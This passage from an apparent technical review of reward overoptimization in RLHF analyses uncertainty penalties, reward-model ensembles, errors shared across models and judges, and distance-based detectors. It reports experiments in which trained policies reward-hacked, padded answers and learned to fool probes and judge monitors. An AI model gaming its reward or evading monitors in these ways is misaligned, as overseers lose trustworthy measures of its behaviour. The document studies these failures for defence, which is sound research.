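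Optimization may not find any joint failures. The trivia experiment had only 116 possible answers, and once Dandapanthula and colleagues had labelled all of them, optimization did no harm. Free text has far too many possible outputs to label them all, but joint failures are also hard to find if they are extremely rare. If they had a probability of one in a trillion, Δ/β would have to reach 27.6 before they made up half of the policy's outputs.

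The advantage may also be smaller than the penalty for drift. Moving the policy entirely onto joint failures gains Δ but incurs a penalty of β · log(1/ε), or 13.8β in the example. A direct cap on how much any output's probability can grow would have a similar effect. Δ measures the advantage over everything else the policy could write, including good answers. If one reference output in 1,000 is a good answer with the same penalized reward as the joint failures, good answers outnumber joint failures by 1,000 to 1 at every value of β.

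A detector's misses do little harm if the bad outputs it misses are all only slightly worse than ordinary ones, even though the policy would still drift towards them. Misses also do little harm if they are random. If every bad output has an independent 10% chance of escaping the penalty each time the policy writes it, all bad outputs face the same expected penalty, and there is no weakly penalized subset for training to find.

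### Experiments with a reward and a detector

Few experiments have trained a policy on a reward minus a detector penalty and also measured what the detector missed. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) reports the most direct one. Its detectors look for reward hacking (exploiting a loophole in the scoring) rather than unfamiliar text, but the objective has the same structure. Wong, Engels and Nanda trained Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, on programming problems with such a loophole, and ran every setting ten times. One detector was a probe, a small classifier that reads the policy's internal activations, and the other was a larger language model used as a judge.

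In most runs, the policy still learned to hack. Wong and colleagues also simulated detectors by randomly flipping 10% or 30% of the correct labels. These simulated detectors matched or beat real detectors that had been at least as accurate before training, which suggests that systematic errors do more damage than random ones.

With the probe, hacking started with outputs that it would have misjudged even before training, as the argument predicts. The policy's activations shifted only later, in ways that lowered the probe's scores. The formula for the optimal policy leaves out this later effect because it treats u as a fixed function of the text. In a separate biography-writing task, a probe caught 68% of hallucinated answers in its own training data but only about 30% of those that emerged during reinforcement learning. Other detectors also missed outputs that fooled the one used in training.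 In three of the programming runs, the judge's accuracy fell by 43%, and the accuracy of three other judges not used in training fell by 30–34%.

Some detectors worked better. In the biography task, combining a more capable judge, a lower threshold and easier prompts fully suppressed the hallucination over 200 training steps. Easier problems also made hacking less common without a detector. In the unmonitored programming runs, the policy hacked in every run on the hard problems but in only 60% of runs on the easy ones, where honest attempts succeeded more often.

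Experiments with uncertainty penalties have had more encouraging results. *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles* (Zhai, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) penalized disagreement among five reward models. The penalty limited the estimated uncertainty and, over the range tested, eliminated overoptimization as measured by a larger gold reward model. *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (Zhang, Ton and colleagues, 2024) estimated uncertainty from the reward model's internal features. This estimate rose under ordinary PPO as the proxy and gold rewards diverged. When the policy trained on a worst-case reward based on the same estimate, uncertainty stayed stable and the gold reward stayed high.

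Stable uncertainty is weak evidence by itself, since joint failures have low estimated uncertainty by definition. The gold rewards are better evidence, and they make it unlikely that joint failures dominated the policy's outputs at the optimization pressure tested. But neither experiment counted joint failures, and a small number of them could barely change the average reward. At Δ/β = 10 in the worked example, the average true reward would fall by only about 0.1 even if every joint failure were five points worse than an ordinary output.

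## Penalties based on disagreement among reward models

According to *RewardUQ*, the most common estimate of a reward's uncertainty is disagreement among several reward models, called an ensemble. Models trained on the same comparisons should give similar scores to answers that resemble the data. Training doesn't force them to agree on unfamiliar answers, so an answer that exploits an error in one model may get ordinary scores from the others. Penalizing disagreement then removes that answer's advantage, unless the other models make the same error.

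### Building the ensemble

The models' training has to differ in some way, or the models would be identical. Coste and colleagues varied only the random seed, which sets the starting weights of the new last layer and the order of the training data. They trained all five models on every comparison, because training on less data makes each model less accurate. Other researchers, including Gleave and Irving, also give each model a different random sample of the comparisons.

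Five full reward models take five times as much memory as one. Designs that use less memory share a single pretrained network and train only small additions to it. Some put several small scoring networks, or heads, on top of the frozen network. Others use low-rank adapters (LoRA), which leave a weight matrix W unchanged and add the product of two thin matrices, B and A. If W has 4,096 rows and columns and the adapter has rank 32, W contains 16.8 million numbers and the adapter about 262,000.

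Adapters on the same network tend to give similar scores, which makes their disagreement a poor measure of uncertainty. Zhai and colleagues therefore add a term to the training loss that encourages the adapters' weights to differ. The term favors a high ratio of the nuclear norm (the sum of the singular values) to the Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of squared entries) for the stacked A matrices of all the adapters. For five rank-1 adapters of equal length, this ratio is 1 if they all point the same way and √5, or about 2.2, if they are all at right angles to each other. Making the weights differ doesn't guarantee that the models make different mistakes.

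### One scale, several rules

Developers have to put the models' scores on a common scale before combining them, because each model's scores can include an arbitrary constant. Suppose one of five models scores every answer ten points lower than the others do. The offset doesn't change how that model ranks the answers, but the model always supplies the lowest score, so a rule that takes the minimum ignores the other four. The spread of the scores also becomes large for every answer, familiar or not. *RewardUQ* calls centring the scores a crucial step that developers often overlook, and does it with the extra loss term that Eisenstein and colleagues use. Zhai and colleagues instead subtract the average uncertainty of all earlier outputs from the uncertainty of each new one, so that only above-average disagreement lowers the reward.

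There are four common ways to combine the scores: the mean, the minimum, the mean minus λ times the variance, and the mean minus λ times the standard deviation (SD). The first three are cases of the formula that Hahami and colleagues derived. The rules can disagree even about three answers to one prompt, as in this example with λ = 0.5:

| Answer | Scores from five models | Mean | Minimum | Mean − 0.5 · variance | Mean − 0.5 · SD |
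|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4, 4, 4, 4, −1 | **3.0** | −1 | 1.0 | **2.0** |
| B | 2, 2, 1.5, 1.5, 1.5 | 1.7 | **1.5** | 1.67 | 1.58 |
| C | 3, 3, 2, 2, 1 | 2.2 | 1 | **1.92** | 1.83 |

Four of the five models rate A highly. Using the minimum rejects a very good answer because of one low score if those four are right, while using the mean selects a bad answer if they are wrong. The variance and the SD lead to different choices because the variance grows with the square of the disagreement. The right λ for a variance penalty also depends on the scale of the rewards, because multiplying every score by ten multiplies the mean and the SD by ten but the variance by a hundred.

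### The first strong result

Coste and colleagues tested the mean, the minimum and the variance penalty using the gold-model design of Gao, Schulman and Hilton. The policy had 1.4 billion parameters, and the reward models had 7 million, 44 million or 1.3 billion. The gold model, a 7-billion-parameter reward model trained on human preferences, labelled pairs of answers to 46,000 prompts. In half of the conditions, the researchers then flipped 25% of the labels at random to imitate disagreement between human raters.

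In best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 samples (8.4 nats), the minimum and the variance penalty showed no overoptimization with or without the flipped labels, but the mean did when labels were flipped. With the 44-million-parameter models, the ensembles raised the final gold score over the average single model by about 30% without flipped labels and by 70–75% with them. These percentages are hard to interpret because they depend on the reward scale's zero point. In prompt-by-prompt comparisons with flipped labels, the ensembles' choices beat those of single models about 58% of the time.

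Part of the benefit of an ensemble is not having to guess which reward model is good. Some of the five single models were overoptimized and others were not, although they differed only in their seeds. Loss on held-out comparisons did not predict which ones would be, and the model with the highest loss was not overoptimized. Going from three models to four helped noticeably, but adding a fifth helped little.

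Reinforcement learning was a harder test. Over 3,000 steps of PPO, mostly below 150 nats, the minimum and the variance penalty reduced overoptimization but did not eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01 eliminated it without notably lowering the gold score. With a single reward model, eliminating it required a coefficient of 0.2, which lowered the gold score considerably. Disagreement grew about 2.5-fold when the policy trained on the mean with noisy labels, but only about 20% when it trained with a variance penalty.

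The researchers also extended training to 10,000 steps with the same small KL penalty and saw no decline in performance. They suggest that performance would stay near its peak no matter how long training continued. But longer training does not necessarily add optimization pressure, because with a fixed KL coefficient it moves the policy toward the best policy for that coefficient, which may be only a limited distance from the reference.

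The evaluator was not independent, because the gold model that judged the policies had also labelled the reward models' training data. The reward models' errors came from small size, limited data and random label flips, and separately trained models are relatively likely to differ in errors of that kind. One published sample suggests that the design may miss other kinds of error. Asked for the airport closest to Seattle, a policy trained on a single reward model repeated that the airport was "a major hub" until it reached the length limit. The policy trained with the variance penalty wrote a more varied answer, but placed the airport 70 miles east of the city, when it is about 14 miles south.

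### Adapter ensembles

Zhai and colleagues tested whether adapters could do the same job with fewer resources. They trained a 1.3-billion-parameter policy to summarize Reddit posts, using five adapters on a 350-million-parameter reward model and a penalty proportional to the SD of the adapters' scores. Optimizing the mean score alone led to clear overoptimization, which the penalty stopped within the run. Averaged over four seeds, the penalized policy also reached a higher gold score, even though its proxy reward was lower. The authors suspect that the penalty also discourages good but unfamiliar answers.

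The term that pushes adapters apart made little difference in tests on fixed data. On the summaries, ensembles with and without it both predicted 69.7% of preferences correctly, with almost the same calibration error. The difference appeared when a policy was trained against them. Disagreement among ordinary adapters rose quickly over the first 50 nats, but then hardly distinguished good outputs from those of overoptimized policies, which lay roughly between 50 and 100 nats. With the extra term, disagreement rose gradually over the whole range.

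The 6-billion-parameter gold model for the summaries had again relabelled the training data. A second experiment, on answers to users' questions, kept the original human labels and used a separately trained 3-billion-parameter evaluator, though it was trained partly on the same dataset. The penalized policy also outperformed standard RLHF with a single reward model in this experiment.

### Uncertainty from a single model

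Zhang and colleagues avoid the ensemble altogether. A reward model turns each prompt and answer into a list of numbers, the last-layer embedding e, and computes the reward as a weighted sum of them. The authors assume that the embedding is good and that the uncertainty lies in the weights, which the model had to learn from a limited set of comparisons. Their estimate is

u = b · √(eᵀ M⁻¹ e), where M = c · I + Σ eᵢeᵢᵀ

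The sum runs over all the answers in the training data, I is the identity matrix, c is a small constant that keeps M invertible, and b sets the width of the confidence region. Suppose embeddings have only two dimensions and the training answers varied along the first but not the second, so that M has 100 and 1 on its diagonal. An answer with embedding (1, 0) then has an uncertainty of 0.1b, and an answer with embedding (0, 1) has ten times as much. The calculation takes little compute because M⁻¹ stays the same throughout training. But two answers with the same embedding always get the same reward and the same uncertainty, so this estimate cannot flag a bad answer that the network represents just like a familiar good one.

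To test the estimate, the authors trained a 7-billion-parameter policy for 1,500 PPO steps with no KL penalty, which encourages severe overoptimization. A 13-billion-parameter gold model had labelled the data and also evaluated the policy. On Reddit summaries, their estimate rose with the gap between proxy and gold reward. Disagreement among three 3-billion-parameter models, with a similar total size, did not rise steadily, and using five such models didn't help.

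They also changed how the penalty works. Penalizing each answer separately means assuming the worst about each one, even when those assumptions contradict each other. In the two-dimensional example, suppose the policy writes answers with embeddings (1, 1) and (1, −1) equally often. Each has an uncertainty of about b, but any weight on the second dimension that lowers one answer's reward raises the other's. Their method, AdvPO, finds the single set of weights that is worst for the policy's average answer. The average embedding is (1, 0), so the deduction is only 0.1b. The full version of AdvPO also compares the policy's answers with a set of acceptable reference answers.

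### Results with independent judges

Results for ensembles are weaker when the evaluator is independent of the reward models. In a second experiment, Zhang and colleagues trained on human preferences with a KL coefficient of 0.05. They used GPT-4 to compare the answers, and human judges settled cases where its verdicts were inconsistent or tied. The table gives AdvPO's wins minus its losses, as a percentage of prompts.

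| AdvPO compared with | Dialogue | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, one reward model, no uncertainty penalty | 11 | 57 |
| Three 3-billion-parameter models, variance penalty | 12.5 | 57 |
| Five adapters, uncertainty penalty | 46.5 | 68 |

AdvPO beat both ensembles by at least as much as it beat PPO without any uncertainty penalty, which suggests that the ensembles did not help here and that the adapters may have done harm. The comparison is indirect, and the ensembles' results come from the developers of AdvPO, a rival method. Checkpoint selection may also have favoured AdvPO. For PPO, the developers kept the checkpoint with the highest proxy reward on validation prompts, which could well be overoptimized. For AdvPO, they also required that uncertainty had stopped rising.

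In *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model*, Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2025) also compared a single reward model with five-model ensembles. They trained a 3-billion-parameter policy with PPO against 8-billion-parameter reward models, and GPT-4o-mini judged its answers against those of GPT-4o. With a single reward model, the policy's win rate peaked at 49.1% after 640 steps. With ensembles, it peaked after 896 steps, at 47.0% for the mean, 50.3% for the minimum and 47.8% for the variance penalty. The ensembles delayed the decline but hardly raised the peak. The models in each ensemble also disagreed about as much on ordinary chat as on mathematics, legal questions, Chinese and Japanese, so their disagreement did not identify unfamiliar text.

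The method that Sun and colleagues propose did better, with a peak of 54.7% after 960 steps, although it too only postponed the decline. It uses one reward model with two outputs, the mean μ and standard deviation σ of a normal distribution over the reward. Training maximizes the probability of the observed preferences, averaged over that distribution. The authors found that σ made a poor penalty by itself, and instead define an answer's uncertainty as the average overlap between its reward distribution and those of other recent answers. For two distributions with the same σ, the overlap is

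exp(−(μ₁ − μ₂)² / (8σ²))

This measure has an odd consequence under optimization pressure, because an answer with an extreme score counts as nearly certain unless the model also gives it a large σ. Suppose σ is 1 for every answer and the other answers have a mean reward of 0. An answer with a mean of 2 has an overlap of 0.61, while one with a mean of 6 has an overlap of 0.01. At the paper's penalty weight of 10, the deductions are 6.1 and 0.1. This might help to explain why performance still declined eventually, but the paper does not test that explanation. The penalty weight also mattered a great deal. At zero, the method behaved much like an ordinary reward model, and at 50 the policy failed to learn a stable strategy.

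### How the designs compare

Each of these experiments changed several things at once, including the size of the reward models, their training data and the penalty. *RewardUQ* isolates the uncertainty estimates by giving four designs the same data and tuning procedure. Two are ensembles, one of small heads and one of adapters. The third randomly switches off parts of a single network and measures how much its reward changes. The fourth is a Bayesian linear layer that calculates uncertainty with nearly the same formula Zhang and colleagues use. The matrix in its formula is built from the differences between chosen and rejected answers, since comparisons provide information only about differences.

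The study scores each design on held-out comparisons, adding points for confident correct predictions and subtracting points for confident wrong ones. A prediction counts as confident if the uncertainty intervals of the two rewards do not overlap. The linear layer scored highest in most settings but scored below the ensemble of heads on one of three training datasets.

The size of the underlying network and its earlier training mattered more than the choice of design. The heads and the linear layer, which use a frozen network, did much better when that network had already been trained as a reward model on about 26 million comparisons. On a general-purpose network, adapters and random switching did better than those two designs because they adjust the network itself. Larger networks brought diminishing returns, which the authors attribute to overconfidence. Most earlier studies started from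 general-purpose networks, so their uncertainty estimates were probably worse than they could have been. The study used held-out labels that did not come from the reward models, but it applied no optimization pressure.

### Weighting updates by reliability

A developer can give uncertain answers less weight in each update instead of subtracting a penalty. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples several answers to each prompt and reinforces each one according to its *advantage* within the group, (r − mean) / SD, where r is the answer's reward. In the paper's example, a concise and useful answer scores 8 and a padded one scores 20. The group mean is 9, so the useful answer has an advantage of −0.15 and the padded one +1.66.

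Their reward model also outputs an interval for each reward, which they calibrate with conformal prediction and convert into a noise variance nᵢ². Subtracting the average noise variance from the variance of the group's scores leaves an estimate of the real variation, s². The new advantage is

s² / (s² + nᵢ²) · (rᵢ − mean) / s

The first factor is the shrinkage weight from the Bayesian remedy for the optimizer's curse. If the padded answer has a noise SD of 12 and the other three answers in the group have an SD of 1, the padded answer's advantage falls from 1.66 to about 0.2. The useful answer's advantage also falls, from −0.15 to about −0.33, because the group mean still includes the inflated score of 20 and the divisor s is smaller than before. The weight can't change an advantage's sign, so training still reinforces the padded answer, though much less than before, and still discourages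 the useful one.

Pan and colleagues measured predictions on fixed data, where their intervals identified reliable scores better than those of the other methods they tried. They leave broader tests in reinforcement learning to later work and warn that a severe shift in the policy's outputs could make the calibration unreliable.

Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, trained policies with a related method in grid worlds and simulated robots with artificial raters, not on language. The method discounts rewards where the value estimates in an ensemble disagree or the raters disagree, and it reduced reward hacking by up to 93.6%. Singha also states an assumption that most work on uncertainty penalties leaves implicit: the expected error in the reward is at most some increasing function of the measured uncertainty. If every model in an ensemble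 overrates an answer by the same amount, the measured disagreement is zero however large the error is.

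## Errors that all the reward models share

A disagreement penalty works only if the reward models disagree where the reward is wrong. To test whether they do, Gleave and Irving trained a gold model on a full set of human comparisons between summaries and used it to label part of the data for training ensembles. The rank correlation between an ensemble's disagreement and its error was 0.25 with three members and reached only 0.36 with 42. In a separate experiment, they used disagreement to choose which comparisons humans would label, and this worked no better than choosing at random.

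Gleave and Irving suspected that their reward models were too alike because all of them started from the same pretrained language model. Eisenstein and colleagues tested this by pretraining several language models, which is expensive.

### Twenty-five reward models per task

They pretrained Google's T5 language model five times at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters. The five copies at each size differed only in the random seed, which sets the starting weights and the sample of text the model reads. They then fine-tuned each copy five times for each of three tasks, which gave 25 reward models per task and size. The tasks were summarizing Reddit posts, answering as a helpful assistant, and summarizing news without factual errors.

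The 25 reward models were almost equally accurate on held-out data, with a standard deviation of at most 1.2 percentage points, but their scores diverged under optimization. When a 3-billion-parameter model chose the best of 64 Reddit summaries, it gave its choices an average score of 2.88. Models from the same pretraining run gave them 2.63, and models from other runs gave them 2.35. Rescoring with a model from the same pretraining run therefore exposes only about half as much inflation as rescoring with one from another run.

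The researchers then averaged the scores of five models at a time. The table shows how often a larger T5 evaluator preferred the chosen output to one from the unoptimized policy.

| Reward for best-of-n | Reddit summaries, n = 64 | Assistant answers, n = 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Five models, different pretraining seeds | 90.0% | 81.6% |
| Five models, different fine-tuning seeds only | 87.3% | 80.5% |
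| One model | 85.3% | 77.9% |

Different pretraining helps, but not dramatically. In reinforcement learning, it also failed to prevent overoptimization of the smallest reward models. As the KL coefficient fell from 0.1 to 0.01 on the Reddit task, the evaluator's average reward fell from −0.40 to −1.78 with a single model and from −0.37 to −0.82 with the pretraining ensemble. The evaluator was trained on the same comparisons as the reward models, so its scores may understate the damage. The ensembles also did better when PaLM 2, which did not have that training, judged them, but its judgments showed more reward hacking.

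Eisenstein and colleagues then looked for specific hacks that survived. On the assistant task, the share of answers formatted as lists rose from about 8% in the human preference data to about 50%. Raters showed no preference for lists, which were equally common among preferred and rejected answers. Reddit summaries doubled in length, as did the longest passage copied from the post. News summaries became shorter and omitted numbers, which reduced the chances for factual errors.

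These policies were trained on the ensemble's mean score. Only three of the five members led to as many lists when used alone, so a more conservative rule for combining scores might have reduced that hack. It would have helped less with the news summaries, which became short and vague under every member.

The paper's explanation is that the models extrapolate in the same way. Ensembles tend to estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad answers in the training data, but to underestimate it far from that boundary. Suppose the comparisons favour longer summaries, and five reward models learn that each extra word adds 0.040, 0.045, 0.050, 0.055 or 0.060 to the reward, but quality actually stops improving after 20 extra words. The mean score keeps rising by 0.05 per word while the SD rises by about 0.007, so subtracting half the SD still leaves a gain of 0.0465 per word at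 any length. Subtracting half the variance eventually stops the growth, because variance rises with the square of the number of extra words, but the penalized reward doesn't peak until 1,000 extra words.

### Splitting the error in two

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, work out what averaging and disagreement can each do about such errors. After putting J reward models on a common scale, write model j's score for an answer as

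rⱼ = q + c + uⱼ

where q is the true reward, c is the error that all the models share on this answer, and uⱼ is model j's individual error. Assume that the errors average zero over the answers to a prompt and are independent of each other, and that every uⱼ has the same variance.

The error of the mean score is c plus the average of the uⱼ. Averaging J independent errors divides their variance by J, so

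variance of the mean's error = Var(c) + Var(u)/J

Disagreement is the variance of the scores around their own mean. Subtracting the mean score from rⱼ removes both q and c and leaves only uⱼ minus the average individual error, so

expected disagreement = (J − 1)/J · Var(u)

The shared error has dropped out of the second formula entirely. If each model's total error variance is σ² and any two models' errors have correlation ρ, then Var(c) = ρσ² and Var(u) = (1 − ρ)σ². The two quantities then always add up to σ². For four models with σ² = 1:

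| Correlation between errors | Variance of the mean's error | Expected disagreement | Effective number of models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 0.625 | 0.375 | 1.6 |
| 0.9 | 0.925 | 0.075 | 1.08 |

The last column is J/(1 + (J − 1)ρ), the number of independent models whose average would be equally accurate. This number cannot exceed 1/ρ, so at a correlation of 0.5 the average of a hundred models is less accurate than the average of two independent ones. Survey statisticians use the same formula for people sampled from the same household or street.

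If the shared error grows while each model's total error stays the same, the models disagree less even as the danger rises. If the shared error grows and the individual errors stay the same, disagreement does not change. A developer who monitors disagreement gets no warning in either case, and in the first case is falsely reassured.

A cleverer statistic than the variance would not help. Take any function h of the prompt and answer that averages zero over the answers to each prompt. Replace the true reward q with q + h and the shared error c with c − h. Every score stays the same, because

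(q + h) + (c − h) + uⱼ = q + c + uⱼ

If five reward models all score a flattering answer three points above a plain one, the flattering answer may be three points better, or all five models may overrate flattery by three points. Any calculation that uses only the scores gives the same result in both cases, although the true rewards differ. Telling the cases apart requires either a measurement from outside the ensemble or an assumption about what shared errors look like, and the scores cannot confirm such an assumption.

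### How search amplifies the shared part

Afrin and Shihab also bound the damage when a policy draws K answers and keeps the one with the highest mean score. Let v be the variance of the mean's error. Apart from any constant offset for the prompt, the expected amount by which the winner's score exceeds its true reward is at most

√(2v · log K)

The expected shortfall in true reward, compared with the best of the K answers, is at most twice that. To prove the first bound, let z₁ to z_K be the K errors. For any t > 0, e^(t·max z) is at most the sum of the e^(t·z), and for errors with tails no heavier than a normal distribution's, each term averages at most e^(t²v/2). Taking logarithms shows that the expected maximum is at most (log K)/t + tv/2, which is smallest at t = √(2 log K / v).

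With 32 answers and the numbers in the table, the bound is 2.63 for a single reward model. Using four reward models lowers it to 2.08 at a correlation of 0.5, but only to 2.53, a 4% reduction, at 0.9. Increasing the number of answers from 32 to 12,500, the most that Coste and colleagues drew, raises each bound by about 65%.

The bound requires light-tailed errors and a v that describes the answers the search produces. It extends to a search that reacts to earlier scores, but only if, given everything the search has already seen, the errors still average zero and their tails are as light as before. Reinforcement learning can easily break this condition. Once a policy has learned to write lists because the reward models overrate them, the errors on its next answers no longer average zero. Afrin and Shihab therefore exclude training in which this happens.

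Their largest comparison of combining rules used five reward models from three model families and 32 answers to each school mathematics problem, with correctness judged against exact answers. Of 120 test problems, 44 had at least one correct answer among the 32. The plain mean picked a correct answer for 12 problems, the minimum and an uncertainty penalty each did so for 13, and the best single reward model did so for 9. None of these differences from the mean was statistically clear. The ensemble did beat the average single model, by 2.8 percentage points (95% interval 0.3 to 5.8), and inflated the winning scores less.

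In this small test, the policy had 360 million parameters and solved about 3% of the problems per attempt, so the mean and the best rules differed by a single problem. The researchers also tried to use 80 pairs of answers to certify a limit on the error. The estimated error variance was typically 0.017, but the allowance for sampling error was about 0.61, which made every limit as wide as the scoring scale. They estimate that a useful certificate would need about 100,000 pairs.

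### Reward models from different companies

Changing the random seed adds only mild diversity to an ensemble, which could instead combine reward models built on different developers' base models. The choice of base model affects the scores. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) had reward models score one-word answers to a question about the greatest thing ever. A model built on Google's Gemma scored variations of "Love" highest, and one built on Meta's Llama scored variations of "Freedom" highest, although the same developer had trained both on the same preference data. The members of an ensemble built only on Llama would share the Llama bias, while those of a mixed ensemble would at least give different scores.

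Mixing model families removes less of the shared error than one might hope. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) gave nine language models from seven families 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another. For each question, Kohli treated the majority answer of 100 human labellers as correct. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the nine judges equivalent to 2.18 independent ones. Adding more similar judges could raise that number to at most about 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. Independent judges of the same accuracy would be unanimously wrong on about 0.02% of such questions.

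Judges from the same family were only slightly more correlated than judges from different families (about 0.44 against 0.39), and the three most similar pairs each combined judges from different families. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors more alike. Some of this agreement may come from questions on which the human majority was doubtful, but even where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine judges were equivalent to only 2.67 independent judges. On a set of preference comparisons, a task much closer to reward modelling, they were equivalent to 1.99.

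Larger surveys found the same pattern. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on four-option questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guesses. More accurate models had more correlated errors, even when they came from different companies. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), failing models chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%.

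Even these correlations can understate the problem, because they do not determine how often all the reward models are wrong together, as Chen (2026) proves in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* Suppose three models each fail on half of all questions, with no correlation between any two. All three fail together on a quarter of the questions if the third fails exactly when the first two both fail or both succeed, but they never all fail together if the third fails exactly when only one of the first two does. On a set of competition mathematics problems, Chen found that 67 models from 21 providers all failed on 5.2% of questions, about 2.5 times as many as a standard statistical model predicted from the pairwise correlations. Only 17 questions had this joint failure, and the 90% interval for the ratio runs from 1.7 to 3.4.

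Most of these measurements come from fixed questions, not from answers that a policy has optimized. Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026), however, trained policies on judges' scores in *Judging the Judges*. On medical questions, training on the mean score of two judges from different companies gave a worse policy than training on the better judge alone (0.307 against 0.338 on a health benchmark). Ignoring the roughly 5% of answers on which the two judges disagreed most raised the result to 0.347, so their disagreement carried useful information.

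Training against any of four single judges made answers between 1.9 and 2.9 times as long as the base model's. With one of these judges, a length penalty brought answers almost back to their original length and the benchmark score rose slightly, so the extra text had not improved the score. Because all four judges rewarded longer answers, a filter that removes answers only when judges disagree cannot stop this growth in length.

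One likely source of such errors is data that developers share. *One Bias After Another* (2026) found signs that reward models favour the writing styles of particular language models, and notes that text from those models is common in widely used preference datasets. Reward models with different base models could learn the same bias from these datasets.

### Evidence from outside the ensemble

A stronger model's opinion can serve as the outside measurement, but it contains errors too. Afrin and Shihab show that if these errors are independent of the ensemble's and have variance τ², the audit overestimates the variance of the ensemble mean's error by exactly τ² and leaves disagreement unchanged. The audit therefore can't distinguish noise in the evaluator from an error the reward models share. This may have affected their estimate that four reward models from three families were worth about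 1.5, because they used a single held-out reward model as the ground truth.

Using two evaluators can remove this distortion. Subtracting each evaluator's score from the ensemble's mean score gives two estimates of the ensemble's error. If the evaluators' own errors are independent of each other and of the ensemble's, they don't contribute to the covariance of the two estimates, which then equals v. Two similar language models are unlikely to meet that condition. In the audit, the rank correlation between two held-out reward models was 0.42 on mathematics and −0.21 on open-ended prompts, where there were no exact answers to check either model against.

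An evaluator that shares the ensemble's error causes the opposite problem, because subtracting its score removes the error that the audit is looking for. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found that language-model judges give higher marks to models whose mistakes resemble their own, even after controlling for accuracy. It also found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable, so a stronger judge is not necessarily more independent.

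An independent check needs different instructions as well as a different model. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained policies to satisfy written lists of criteria, with one language model checking each criterion. They then gave the same answers and criteria to three stronger judge models from different companies. With a weak checker on medical questions, the share of newly credited criteria that all three judges rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training. With a stronger checker, it stayed between 15% and 21%.

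The three judges had exposed the weak checker's errors, but they used the same criteria. Even with the stronger checker, judges preferred the trained policy only when they were given the criteria; otherwise they preferred the original model. The trained policy's answers were more complete but less accurate, less concise and less relevant, and adding more judges with the same criteria would not have revealed these declines.

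Human ratings avoid errors that come only from the models, as long as raters see answers from the trained policy. In the earlier worked example, joint failures made up one in a million of the reference policy's answers and 2.2% of the trained policy's at Δ/β = 10. For a 95% chance of including at least one joint failure, a random sample needs about 135 answers from the trained policy, or about three million from the reference policy. The ratings must also continue throughout training, because the policy keeps changing.

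Raters can share the error too, if the reward models learned it from them. Gleave and Irving describe an earlier project that collected 60,000 comparisons of summaries and produced a model that copied the opening sentences of each article. The researchers suspected that hurried raters had preferred copied sentences because their accuracy was easy to check. If so, more ratings made in the same hurry would have confirmed the mistake. Slower checks against the source article, or tasks with exact answers, would provide better evidence.

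Some changes in the assistant's answers can be detected without judging their quality. Counting the lists in the answers and comparing the count with the preference data would have shown the jump from 8% to 50%, however the reward models scored lists. But a count shows only that the answers have changed, not whether they are worse, and someone has to think of counting lists first. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest a more general method, in which uncertainty estimates depend explicitly on how far an answer is from the preference data. Such estimates can rise even where all the reward models agree.

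## Penalties based on distance from familiar data in a model's internal features

When five reward models all overrate a strange answer, disagreement between them doesn't reveal the error, but the answer may still be far from anything in the preference data. Measuring that distance requires a way to compare texts. Counting shared words works badly because two good answers to the same question may have few words in common. Most methods instead compare *feature vectors*, the lists of numbers that a neural network computes from each text on the way to its output. Zhang and colleagues, for example, use last-layer embeddings.

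### Measuring the distance

A developer first passes a set of familiar outputs through the network. From their vectors, the developer calculates the mean μ and the covariance matrix Σ, which records how much each feature varies and how each pair of features varies together. The *Mahalanobis distance* of a new vector s from the familiar ones is then

D(s) = √((s − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (s − μ))

With a single feature, this distance is the number of SDs between s and the mean. With several, it also accounts for correlations between them. Suppose one feature tracks an answer's length and another its level of detail. Each has a mean of 0 and an SD of 1, and their correlation among familiar answers is 0.8. A long, detailed answer at (1, 1) has a distance of 1.05, while a long answer with little detail, at (1, −1), has a distance of 3.16, even though the straight-line distance is 1.41 for both. If the familiar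 vectors are normally distributed, 57% of them are farther out than the first answer but only 0.7% are farther out than the second, although neither of the second answer's features is unusual by itself.

Real vectors have many more features, so a single unusual feature is harder to notice. With 128 normally distributed features, familiar outputs have a typical distance of about 11.3, the square root of 128. If the features are independent, shifting one of them by 4 SDs raises the typical distance only to 12. A test that flags the most distant 1% of familiar outputs would flag about one in ten of the shifted outputs. A test on the shifted feature alone would flag more than nine in ten, but the developer would have to know which feature to test.

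In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) found this problem in image classifiers. They measured detection by AUROC, the chance that a detector ranks a random unfamiliar input as stranger than a random familiar one (50% is guessing). Keeping only the most useful directions in the feature space raised the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance by more than 10 points on average. But they had to look at the unfamiliar images to choose those directions, and the best choice for one set of images made detection worse on others.

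### A reward model with compressed features

*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* trains the reward model to discard irrelevant features. The reward model, InfoRM, converts each text into a mean and a standard deviation for each of 128 or 256 features. It then draws a random value for each feature, and a small network computes the reward from these values.

Besides the usual preference loss, training charges for the KL divergence between each feature's distribution and a normal distribution with mean 0 and SD 1. For a feature with mean m and SD t, this divergence is

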